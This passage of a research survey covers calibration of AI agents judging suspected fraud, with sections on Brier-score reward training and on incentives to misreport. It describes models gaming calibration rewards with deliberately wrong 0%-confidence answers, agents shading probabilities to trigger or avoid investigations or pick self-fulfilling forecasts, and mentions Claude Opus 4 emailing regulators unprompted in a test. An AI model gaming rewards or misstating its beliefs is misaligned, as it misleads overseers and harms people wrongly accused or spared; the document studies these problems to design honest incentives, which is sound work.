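Dai and colleagues also varied the number of labeled examples from 0 to 50 for Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna, using 500 new cases per sample. In the credit world, examples helped both models. In peer review, they reduced Jev's average KL divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. In covert transfer, Jev's results hardly changed, and Luna did best with no examples.

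The researchers do not identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that the examples contain verdicts, not probabilities. Without examples, a model has to rely on general knowledge, such as that strong papers usually get accepted, which gives little basis for extreme probabilities. With 50 verdicts, it can fit a rule that explains them all. But some of the verdicts are partly luck, because the peer-review world adds a hidden random adjustment to each paper's score. If the rule fits the luck as well, which statisticians call overfitting, it will be wrong about new papers, and a model that uses it will state extreme probabilities.

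Irrelevant details make it easier to find a false rule. Each covert-transfer memo includes eight such details, six of which have only two possible values, such as whether the logs are in the East or West region. With 25 examples, it is more likely than not that at least one of those six will, by chance, show a gap of 25 percentage points or more between the leak rates for its two values. If that detail were the log region, an agent that took the gap seriously would suspect workers because of where their logs are stored.

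The same 25 examples usually contain enough information to find the real rule. They include about eight reports of each type, of which roughly four are leaks. In all four, the letter at the correct position is in the memo's range. The chance of this happening at any given wrong position is less than 1 in 2,000. So whether the examples help depends on whether the model considers the right kind of rule. This could explain why Luna's response differs so much between worlds and samples, but that has not been established.

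A company that shows an agent a few dozen resolved fraud cases could therefore make the agent's probabilities worse. The company can check by scoring the agent on other resolved cases, with and without the examples.

### Decision models on phishing emails

Phishing detection is closer to everyday fraud work than letter puzzles are. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad, Khalid et al., 2026) compared Jev with three text-generating models on 1,500 emails, 740 of them phishing. The models received details such as the sender, the subject line, the number of spelling mistakes, an urgency score and whether there was a link, but not the body of the email.

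The last column below compares each Brier score with the 0.25 that a model would get by stating the base rate for every email.

| | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.170 | 0.159 | 32% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.176 | 0.162 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.201 | 0.183 | 19% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.232 | 0.218 | 7% |

Jev did best on both measures, but its lead over Nvidia's Nemotron is too small to trust after a single run. Jev was not well calibrated, since its probabilities differed from the actual rates by 16 percentage points on average. It flagged 725 of the 740 phishing emails, but also 290 of the 760 legitimate ones.

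The data have weaknesses that affect all four models. An individual posted them on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and Malik and colleagues found no documentation of how the emails were labeled. If some of the emails labeled "legitimate" were really phishing, Jev would have fewer false alarms than it appears to.

### Decision models as checkers of other models' statements

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by language models. They gave five decision models 9,852 items and asked for the probability that each contained a particular kind of error, such as a claim that contradicts a known fact or one that the source document does not support. For comparison, they asked GPT-6 Sol, a text-generating model, for a verdict with probability estimates.

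All the models were overconfident on average. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points for Jev, Perplexity Decider, Clef and d1, by 16 points for GPT-6 Sol, and by 18 points for GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI offers in a decision version. Returning a probability instead of text is evidently not enough to make a model well calibrated. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence and the model for only 15%, so a good result on one kind of file is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

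Liu and colleagues counted how many of each model's errors came with a confidence of at least 90%. The share was 69% for GPT-6 Sol, 47% for GPT-6 Luna and between 10% and 30% for the other four. These figures partly reflect how often a model states high confidence at all:

| | Share of all answers at 90% confidence or more | Share of errors at 90% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 69% |
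| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 47% |
| Clef | 25% | 10% |

A model that always stated 95% would make all of its errors with high confidence, even if it were right 95% of the time. Comparing the two columns is more informative. Answers that Clef gave with at least 90% confidence were about 0.4 times as likely to be wrong as its average answer. For GPT-6 Sol the figure was about 0.8, so its high confidence was only a weak sign that it was right. The accuracy of the confident answers also matters. GPT-6 Luna was right only 77% of the time when it stated at least 90%.

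In the part of this test most like checking an invoice against a contract, models check a statement against a source document. Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol had the same balanced accuracy here (the average of the shares of faulty and sound items that a model classifies correctly). But Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the faulty items and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If only 1% of items were faulty, about 18% of Perplexity Decider's flags would be right, compared with about 3% of GPT-6 Sol's.

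### Conflicting results on other tasks

Other comparisons of decision models disagree about their calibration. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that the strongest decision models were as accurate as text models that reason before answering, and better calibrated than every text-generating model it tested. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated political science studies, Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities on all eight tasks compared. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, was about as well calibrated as Jev when human judgments were the standard. *Beyond Ranking* (2026), however, compared models' probabilities that search results were relevant with human assessors' judgments, and found that none of the models, including Jev, was calibrated.

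The form of the question may explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when it chose among options but slightly underconfident for single yes-or-no questions, so true statements frequently got less than 50%. When asked separately about each of 28 emotions in a text, Jev answered yes too readily. It answered each question in isolation, with no indication that only one or two emotions usually apply.

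Asking about bribery, false invoices and theft in separate questions would probably produce the same excess. This is another reason for an auditor to offer all the explanations, including innocent ones, as options in a single question.

### What a real audit adds

ProbabilityBench's covert-transfer world has a base rate of 50%, and nearly half of the emails in the phishing test were phishing. Wrongdoing is much rarer in most companies, which greatly changes the correct answers. If a share b of workers leak the tag, the probability after a match is 26b/(26b + m(1 − b)).

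| What the memo gives | 50% of workers leak | 10% leak | 1% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact tag | 96.3% | 74.3% | 20.8% |
| A four-letter range | 86.7% | 41.9% | 6.2% |
| An eight-letter range | 76.5% | 26.5% | 3.2% |

In a company where one worker in a hundred leaks, a worker is probably innocent even after an exact match. Similarly, if 1% of emails were phishing and Jev's error rates stayed the same, only about 2.5% of its flags would be right.

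Like ConfidenceBench, the covert-transfer world is no test of small suspicions. At the four-letter setting, the true probability is always 0%, 86.7% or 92.9%.

A model can score poorly in this world because it fails to find the rule about positions, or because it finds the rule but misjudges how much a match proves. The second weakness is more relevant, since auditors usually know how a false invoice works. The researchers could isolate it by stating the rule and a base rate in the memo. The task would then be mostly arithmetic, which language models can do when given the figures, and a failure would be easy to interpret.

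A real auditor can also gather more evidence. Suppose 1% of workers leak the tag, and those workers do so in every report. After one exact match, the probability of leaking is 21%. A second matching report would raise it to 87%, and a third to over 99%. ProbabilityBench gives the model one report and no way to ask for another, so it cannot test whether an agent would look for a second report before accusing the worker.

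Nobody in the covert-transfer world has a motive, and workers leak the tag purely at random. The memo doesn't include whether another agent used the tag or what the leak would achieve. In a real file, an agent would have to weigh evidence such as an employee's debts, a manager's angry email or a supplier's plausible excuse, and no formula gives the correct weight for any of them. The Werewolf games had many motives and arguments, but their suspicion scores relied on the players' own reports of deception.

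Dai and colleagues suggest having a language model write the memos in more natural prose. That model would have to be given only the visible facts, not whether the worker was guilty, or it might make guilty workers sound more suspicious. It would also have to include every fact clearly enough for a reader to recover it. If either condition weren't met, the calculated probability might be wrong for the text that the model under test reads.

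## Training models with the Brier score as reward

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model as well as grade it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. If the reward includes the Brier score, the model should learn to state probabilities that match the facts. Researchers have tried this with models' confidence in their own answers and with forecasts of real events, but the studies described here did not train models on suspicions of wrongdoing.

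### A reward for right answers and honest doubt

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward favors guessing over answering "I don't know", as do the test scores that Kalai and colleagues criticized. A lucky guess also gets the full reward whether the model states 10% or 95% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence c. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

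$$R = z-(c-z)^2$$

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, any confidence | 1 | 0 |
| RLCR, confidence 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLCR, confidence 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.9025 |

Stating 95% instead of 50% raises the reward by about 0.25 if the answer is right and lowers it by about 0.65 if it is wrong. Stating 95% therefore gives a higher expected reward than stating 50% only if the answer has more than a 72.5% chance of being right.

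Damani and colleagues prove that this reward doesn't favor deliberately wrong answers stated with 0% confidence, even though such answers carry no penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, while a deliberate error gets 0. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

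Unlike the Brier score, the log score can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. If a model has probability p of being right and reports it, its expected reward with a log penalty is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%, so a model in that range would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw at most five draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The version trained with the log score gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. The Brier version was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary questions the log version did not resort to invalid answers in this way, but it was slightly less accurate than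 the Brier version.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to learn to recognize when evidence was missing. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

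| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was almost as accurate as ordinary training and far better calibrated. On unfamiliar questions, it roughly halved the model's original calibration error, but the remaining gap between stated confidence and accuracy, 21 percentage points on average, is large. Ordinary training made calibration on those questions worse than it was before training.

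Most of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA came from stating lower confidence in general, rather than from spotting particular errors. Its Brier score was 0.21, against 0.37 for ordinary training. A model with RLCR's accuracy of 62.1% that stated 62.1% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.235.

The reward mattered much more for calibration than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. RLCR improved calibration less for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.36 after ordinary training and 0.23 after RLCR.

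*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of deliberate errors differently. The model first wrote an answer, which the training then treated as fixed, and a log score rewarded only the confidence. On trivia questions, the calibration error of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, with no change in accuracy. The benefit carried over to medical exam questions, where the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but not to common-sense questions, where it stayed near 0.29. This design is a closer match for an audit because an auditing agent also judges an event that it can no longer change.

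### Confidence values that training rarely tries

A reward can only reinforce what the model writes. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models put fewer than 5% of their stated confidences below 0.5, and argued in September 2026 that stating low confidence so rarely limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. They call a model's distribution of stated confidences before training its "confidence prior".

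They treat the stated confidence as a choice among values c₁, c₂ and so on. The model states cᵢ with probability πᵢ, which it computes from an internal score ηᵢ. Let uᵢ be the average reward for stating cᵢ. The model's average reward over all its choices is J = Σπᵢuᵢ.

Training adjusts the internal scores in whatever direction raises J. A small increase in ηᵢ makes cᵢ more likely and every other value proportionally less likely, so the effect on the average reward is

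$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

The term in brackets is how much better cᵢ is than the model's average choice, and πᵢ is how often the model states cᵢ. A value that the model almost never states therefore gets almost no reinforcement, even if it is excellent.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 30%. The average Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%. The gradient toward stating 30% is the probability that the model states it, multiplied by how far its penalty is below the model's average. If the model states each value half the time, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.211, or 0.106. If it states 30% only once in a hundred answers, the gradient is 0.01 × 0.418, or 0.004, which is 25 times smaller even though 30% is now further ahead of the model's average. In practice, training estimates the gradient from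 a small sample of answers, and a sample of eight would include a 30% only about 8% of the time.

This shows that learning will be slow, but it may still succeed. The gradient is small but never zero, and practice on one question can change what the model states on others. To test whether the habit survives training, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems and tracked its answers. The calibration error fell during training, but the AUC did not improve.

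Both can happen at once if the model only changes the confidence it states most often, for example from 95% to 70% when it is right 70% of the time. The trained model also lowered its confidence too little on hard problems. Its pass rate dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

The final tests were less discouraging than the training curve. The average AUC over eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after RLCR. The confidence prior seems to limit the benefit of this kind of training but not eliminate it.

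Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate examples) before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (0 or 1). If the model answers correctly in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 answers is still 60%.

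The model solved many questions on every attempt or on none, so 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore picked equal numbers of examples for each target value, which gave the model practice in stating values across the whole range. They trained it to state the targets for both right and wrong answers, but to imitate the reasoning only from right ones.

CalibSFT was tested on 16 benchmarks, eight in mathematics and eight in general reasoning, a domain unfamiliar to the model.

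| | Calibration error, mathematics | AUC | Calibration error, general reasoning | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Imitation alone improved calibration on general reasoning but made discrimination worse, and the combination did best on every measure. CalibSFT also improved average calibration and discrimination with the four other reinforcement learning methods tested, without lowering average accuracy. Outside mathematics, however, discrimination improved only slightly, with the AUC rising from 0.69 to 0.71.

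### Confident wrong answers before and after training

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, April 2026) reported how training changed a model's mistakes. For a stated confidence p, the model received a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the same as RLCR's reward, since 1 − (1 − p)² equals 2p − p².

The researchers define a confident error as a wrong answer with a confidence above 50%. The share of wrong answers that were confident errors fell with training from 92.4% to 34.9%. With a cutoff of 70%, it fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. These percentages warrant some caution because the paper also describes a judge model that sorted the errors by reading the reasoning and ignoring the stated confidence, which conflicts with the definition.

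The other results suggest that the model did more than state low confidence on everything, which alone could have reduced its confident errors. Its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8% with training, while its Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating 35.8% would have scored 0.230, so the model's stated confidence had a skill score of about 28%.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker meaning "uncertain" while it was still reasoning. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If p is the chance of being right, the expected reward is 3.5p with the marker and 5p − 2(1 − p) without it. Writing the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when p is below a fixed threshold of 4/7, or about 57%. After training, the marker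 appeared in 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0%.

### Forecasting questions with real outcomes

The nearest precedent for training models on suspicions is training them on forecasts, because a forecaster states the probability of an event in the world rather than the probability that its own answer is correct. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and stated the probability of "yes". Its reward was minus the Brier score.

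The researchers first used 10,000 questions and later added 100,000 computer-generated ones. They showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it would have learned the outcomes themselves. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model did better than OpenAI's larger o1 but worse than the betting market:

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
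|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The standard training algorithm, GRPO, pushed forecasts toward 0% and 100% because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, a step that He and colleagues dropped when training models to follow confidence targets. With this division, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced the same overconfidence to the division and found that two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, stayed well calibrated.

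A formula from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, shows where the probabilities go. The division makes the model aim at a distorted target, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of the rewards under that outcome. Suppose the model's forecasts lie close to some value m. With a Brier reward, the spread is proportional to 1 − m if the event happens and to m if it doesn't. For an event with true probability q, the distorted target is then

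$$\tilde q=\frac{qm}{qm+(1-q)(1-m)}$$

The target odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true probability is 30% and the model already states 30%, the target is about 16%. Once the model states 16%, the target is about 7%, and it continues to fall toward 0. Probabilities above 50% drift toward 100% in the same way. An agent trained this way on fraud cases could end up stating a probability of fraud near 0 when 30% is justified, even though the Brier score itself is proper.

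In August 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules as rewards, without the division, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, of which 27% resolved to "yes", and tested it on 965 others. Always stating the test set's base rate of 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

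| Reward | Brier score | Skill score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 9% | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 19% | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 19% | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 18% | 0.045 | 0.737 |

Training roughly doubled the skill score, but the choice of scoring rule made little difference. The rule with extra weight on low probabilities did no better than the others, although it seems suited to rare wrongdoing, and the researchers warn that it may be especially sensitive to the base rate. They trained only one model per rule for the main comparison, so small differences could be due to chance.

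The untrained model's low skill score is typical. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked untrained models questions without giving them any news. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for predicting the base rate alone. Newer or larger Claude models did not do significantly better.

An agent investigating a supplier also has to find its evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained an agent that searched old news for itself and forecast each event on several dates before the outcome. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that adds up the errors for all possible outcomes. When the original and trained models read identical articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. When the same model read articles found by each agent, the trained agent's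 articles improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. Some of it did not require evidence, since the trained model also scored 0.035 better when it saw only the question.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a smaller search agent on about 2,100 Polymarket questions improved its calibration by 30% to 40%. The agent finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 to Opus's 0.256 on 265 questions, but that difference is too small to tell which is better. On the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, stating 50% every time would have scored 0.250, slightly better than either.

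### Rewarding an accurate suspicion

To train an agent on suspicions, a developer would have it state the probability that "this person did it" instead of "my answer is correct". Let y be 1 if the person did it and 0 if not, and let q be the agent's stated probability. Copying RLCR directly would give the reward y − (q − y)². In RLCR the first term encourages better answers, but here the agent can't change whether someone committed fraud last year. If the developer assigns the files, y is the same whatever the agent writes, so the first term can be dropped, leaving −(q − y)², as in the forecasting studies. If the agent chooses its own files, the first term would reward it for seeking out guilty people.

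The claim must be fixed in advance and clear enough for someone to settle. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration and let the model choose its answers, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. An agent that words its own accusations could similarly accuse a supplier of something absurd, state 0%, and collect the full reward. The forecasting questions are good examples to follow. One is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026, and its terms exclude informal understandings and one-sided pauses.

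Training with the Brier score requires a label for every case, including files that nobody had reason to suspect. The agent also learns from the mistakes in those labels. Suppose investigators confirm 60% of real frauds and never accuse an honest supplier. Files with a 50% chance of fraud will get a guilty label only 30% of the time, so the agent will learn to state 30%. That is the correct probability that investigators will confirm fraud, but it is too low as the probability of fraud itself. Labels also take much longer to arrive for fraud cases than for forecasting questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on a live stream of such questions, with rewards from real outcomes.

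The training set also needs enough guilty and innocent cases. The five-rule comparison had about 1,900 questions that resolved to "yes". If 2% of a company's files involve wrongdoing, the company would have to investigate more than 95,000 files to find that many cases of wrongdoing.

The agent must also sometimes write small probabilities, because the reward will have few chances to reinforce an answer like 2% if the agent almost never gives it. CalibSFT can't be copied directly, because its targets come from how often a model solves a question. Asking a model 50 times whether one supplier is guilty doesn't show how likely that supplier is to be guilty. Invented cases with known probabilities, like those in ProbabilityBench, could provide the targets instead.

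### If nearly all the training cases are guilty

Most records of wrongdoing come from proven cases, so a developer could easily have 980 guilty files and 20 innocent ones. An agent that begins by stating 50% for every file has a Brier score of 0.25. If it learns to state 98% for every file, its score improves to 0.0196. That is 92% of the possible improvement, made without reading any evidence, and perfect judgment could improve the score by only another 0.0196. If all the files were guilty, the agent could earn a perfect score by always stating 100%, and it could not improve its score by reading the evidence.

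At a company where 2% of files involve wrongdoing, the agent that always states 98% would have a Brier score of 0.94, close to the worst possible. Learning to read the evidence would only partly solve the problem. Suppose a file contains evidence that is 20 times as common among innocent suppliers as among guilty ones. The correct probability of guilt for that file is 71% in the training set but 0.1% at the company.

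Elkan's rule for changing base rates could correct the agent's numbers by dividing the odds by 2,401. But the correction would need very precise inputs, because a stated 99% would become 4%, while a stated 99.9% would become 29%. Few models distinguish reliably between 99% and 99.9%, and many would round both to the same number.

Training on equal numbers of guilty and innocent files would work better. An agent that ignored the evidence could then score no better than 0.25, so any improvement from 0.25 towards 0 would have to come from telling the files apart. The correction for a 2% base rate would divide the odds by only 49. A developer could also vary the share of guilty files between batches and state it in each prompt, so that the agent practices combining a base rate with the evidence. The innocent files should include suppliers who looked suspicious but turned out to be honest. If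 all the innocent suppliers have tidy paperwork, the agent may learn only to recognize untidy paperwork.

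## When a stated probability triggers an investigation

Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best strategy only for a forecaster who cares about nothing except the score. Most work on such rules also assumes that a forecast cannot affect the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, citing an explicit statement by McCarthy from 1956. Both assumptions are reasonable for a weather forecaster, who can't cause rain by predicting it. But an agent that states a 50% probability of fraud may cause a company to open an investigation, and the agent may care whether that happens.

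### A small preference can outweigh the score

Suppose an agent believes that the probability of fraud is 40% and knows that the company investigates every supplier rated at 50% or more. If it honestly states 40%, its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. Overstating adds the squared difference between the stated probability and the belief, so stating 50% adds (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01, which makes the expected score only about 4% worse. The agent does better by stating 50% if it values an investigation at more than 0.01 on the same scale as the score. An agent like Claude Opus 4, which emailed regulators unprompted in Anthropic's test, might well value an investigation that much.

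An agent that prefers to avoid trouble has the opposite incentive. If it believes the probability of wrongdoing is 60%, it can state 49.9%, which worsens its expected score by only about 0.01, and the company will not investigate the supplier.

Under the Brier score, an agent that values an investigation at v will overstate any belief that is less than √v below the threshold. If v is 0.01, it will overstate beliefs up to 10 percentage points below the threshold. Low thresholds are especially easy to cross. If the company asks for a delivery note at 5%, an agent that is certain a supplier is honest can still trigger the request with a penalty of only 0.0025. The log score protects better against this. Raising a 1% belief to 5% adds 0.0016 to the expected penalty under the Brier score and 0.025 under the log score.

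Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), studied experts who care about the decision that follows from their forecast. He proposed compensating experts for decisions they dislike, so that they no longer prefer one decision over another. For an agent that values an investigation at 0.01, the company would deduct 0.01 from the agent's reward for each investigation. This works only if the company knows the agent's preference. If the company deducts 0.03 instead, the agent will want to avoid investigations.

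### Files that nobody checks

Even an agent that cares only about its score can have a reason to lie. If the company investigates only suppliers rated at 50% or more, it never learns the truth about the others, so it can't score those reports. Suppose the agent's reward is minus the Brier score for suppliers that are investigated and zero for the rest. If the agent believes a supplier is 60% likely to have done wrong, it expects −0.24 from stating 60% and 0 from stating 49%. It will therefore state a probability below 50% for every supplier it is unsure about.

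Making the reward positive creates the opposite problem. If the agent earns 1 minus the Brier score for each investigated file, it can state 50% for a supplier it considers 10% likely to be fraudulent and earn 0.75 whatever the investigators find. Stating 10% would earn nothing because the file wouldn't be investigated, so the agent will send even unpromising files to the investigators.

### Forecasts that choose between actions

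Economists and computer scientists found a similar problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In such a market, people forecast the result of each action an organization could take, and the organization uses the forecasts to choose one. It then sees only that action's result. Hanson suggested canceling the bets on the other actions.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that scoring an expert's stated probabilities can reward lying when those probabilities determine which action is taken. They considered a single expert who states each action's chance of a good result, and an organization that always takes the action with the highest stated chance. They proved that if a scoring rule treats good and bad results symmetrically, as the Brier score does, it can't guarantee that the expert names the best action and gives its chance honestly.

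Suppose a company wants to recover money from a supplier. The agent believes that a visit has a 50% chance of success and a letter has a 5% chance. If it says so, the company visits, and the agent expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it states 4% for the visit and 5% for the letter, the company sends the letter and never tests the lie about the visit, and the agent expects a better score of 0.0475.

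*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that, apart from rare exceptions, an expert's best report is the honest one only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the expert reports, and the organization adjusts the score for that chance. The simplest way is to divide the score by it. Every action needs a chance because, if the organization will never take some action, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

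If the company takes the favored action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time, it divides the agent's penalty by the probability of the action it took, 0.95 or 0.05. This cancels the probabilities, so the agent expects the same total penalty as if the company had tried both actions. An honest agent expects a total of 0.25 + 0.0475, or about 0.30. Stating 4% for the visit would add (0.5 − 0.04)², or about 0.21.

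Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

For suspicions of fraud, the two actions are investigating a supplier and leaving it alone. The company could investigate every supplier rated at 50% or more and a random 5% of the rest. It would multiply the penalties for the random cases by 20. An agent whose estimate is 60% then has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.252 if it states 49%, so it can't gain by stating a probability below the threshold.

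However, Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which action is taken. Random checks remove the incentive to avoid being scored, but an agent that would give up 0.02 of its score to avoid an investigation will still state 49%, because it loses 0.012 on the score and gains the equivalent of 0.019 by avoiding 95% of the investigations.

### Giving the agent a share in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied the case where the company always follows the expert's recommendation instead of randomizing, and the expert cares only about its payment. They found that a scoring rule can then strictly reward honesty about which action is best and how much the company will gain from it on average, but not about any other detail of the result. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would encourage the expert to recommend actions with predictable results instead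 of good ones. They also proved that every suitable rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

To apply this to investigations, let t be the threshold. Investigating a guilty supplier counts as a gain of 1 − t, investigating an innocent one as a loss of t, and leaving a supplier alone as zero. If the probability of fraud is p, an investigation is worth p − t on average, which is positive when p is above t. The company offers the agent shares in this result at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily with each share. The agent buys until the price reaches p − t, so the number of shares it buys reveals its belief.

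The company can turn this into a scoring rule. With a suitable price schedule, an agent that states q, at or above t, receives

$$(1-t)^2-(1-q)^2 \ \text{ if the supplier is guilty,}\qquad t^2-q^2 \ \text{ if innocent,}$$

and an agent that states less than t receives nothing. With a threshold of 50%, an agent that states 80% gains 0.21 if the supplier is guilty and loses 0.39 if it is innocent. If it really believes 80%, it expects to gain 0.09. If it believes only 40%, it expects to lose 0.15.

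This rule needs no random checks, but it has two weaknesses. First, the agent scores zero for any number below the threshold, so it has no reason to distinguish a 1% suspicion from a 45% one. Second, it also scores zero for stating exactly 50%, so it can trigger an investigation without lowering its score.

The company can fix the second weakness by giving the agent one share at the start. An agent that believes the probability is 40% now expects to lose 0.1 if it triggers an investigation, ten times the 0.01 it would lose under the Brier score. A preference worth 0.01 would sway it only when its belief was within one percentage point of the threshold, instead of ten.

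### Predictions that affect their own outcome

An agent's report can change whether an auditor confirms that a supplier committed fraud last year, though not whether the supplier did. Suppose the agent has to state the probability that an auditor will confirm fraud. Auditors investigate only suppliers rated at 50% or more, and they always find fraud if there is any. If the agent believes a supplier is 60% likely to have committed fraud and states 60%, auditors will investigate and its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it states 0% instead, nobody will investigate, so no fraud will be confirmed and the agent will get a perfect score of 0.

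Both forecasts are accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes will happen after making it. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the prediction alarms them. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to choose the forecast that is better for the bank.

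The influence can also be gradual. Suppose auditors work harder on files with higher stated probabilities, so that the chance of confirmation is 16% plus a fifth of whatever the agent states. The stated probability then matches the chance of confirmation only at 20%, where the expected Brier score is 0.160. But the agent can get a better score, 0.154, by stating 10%, although the chance of confirmation is then 18%. The lower chance of confirmation makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

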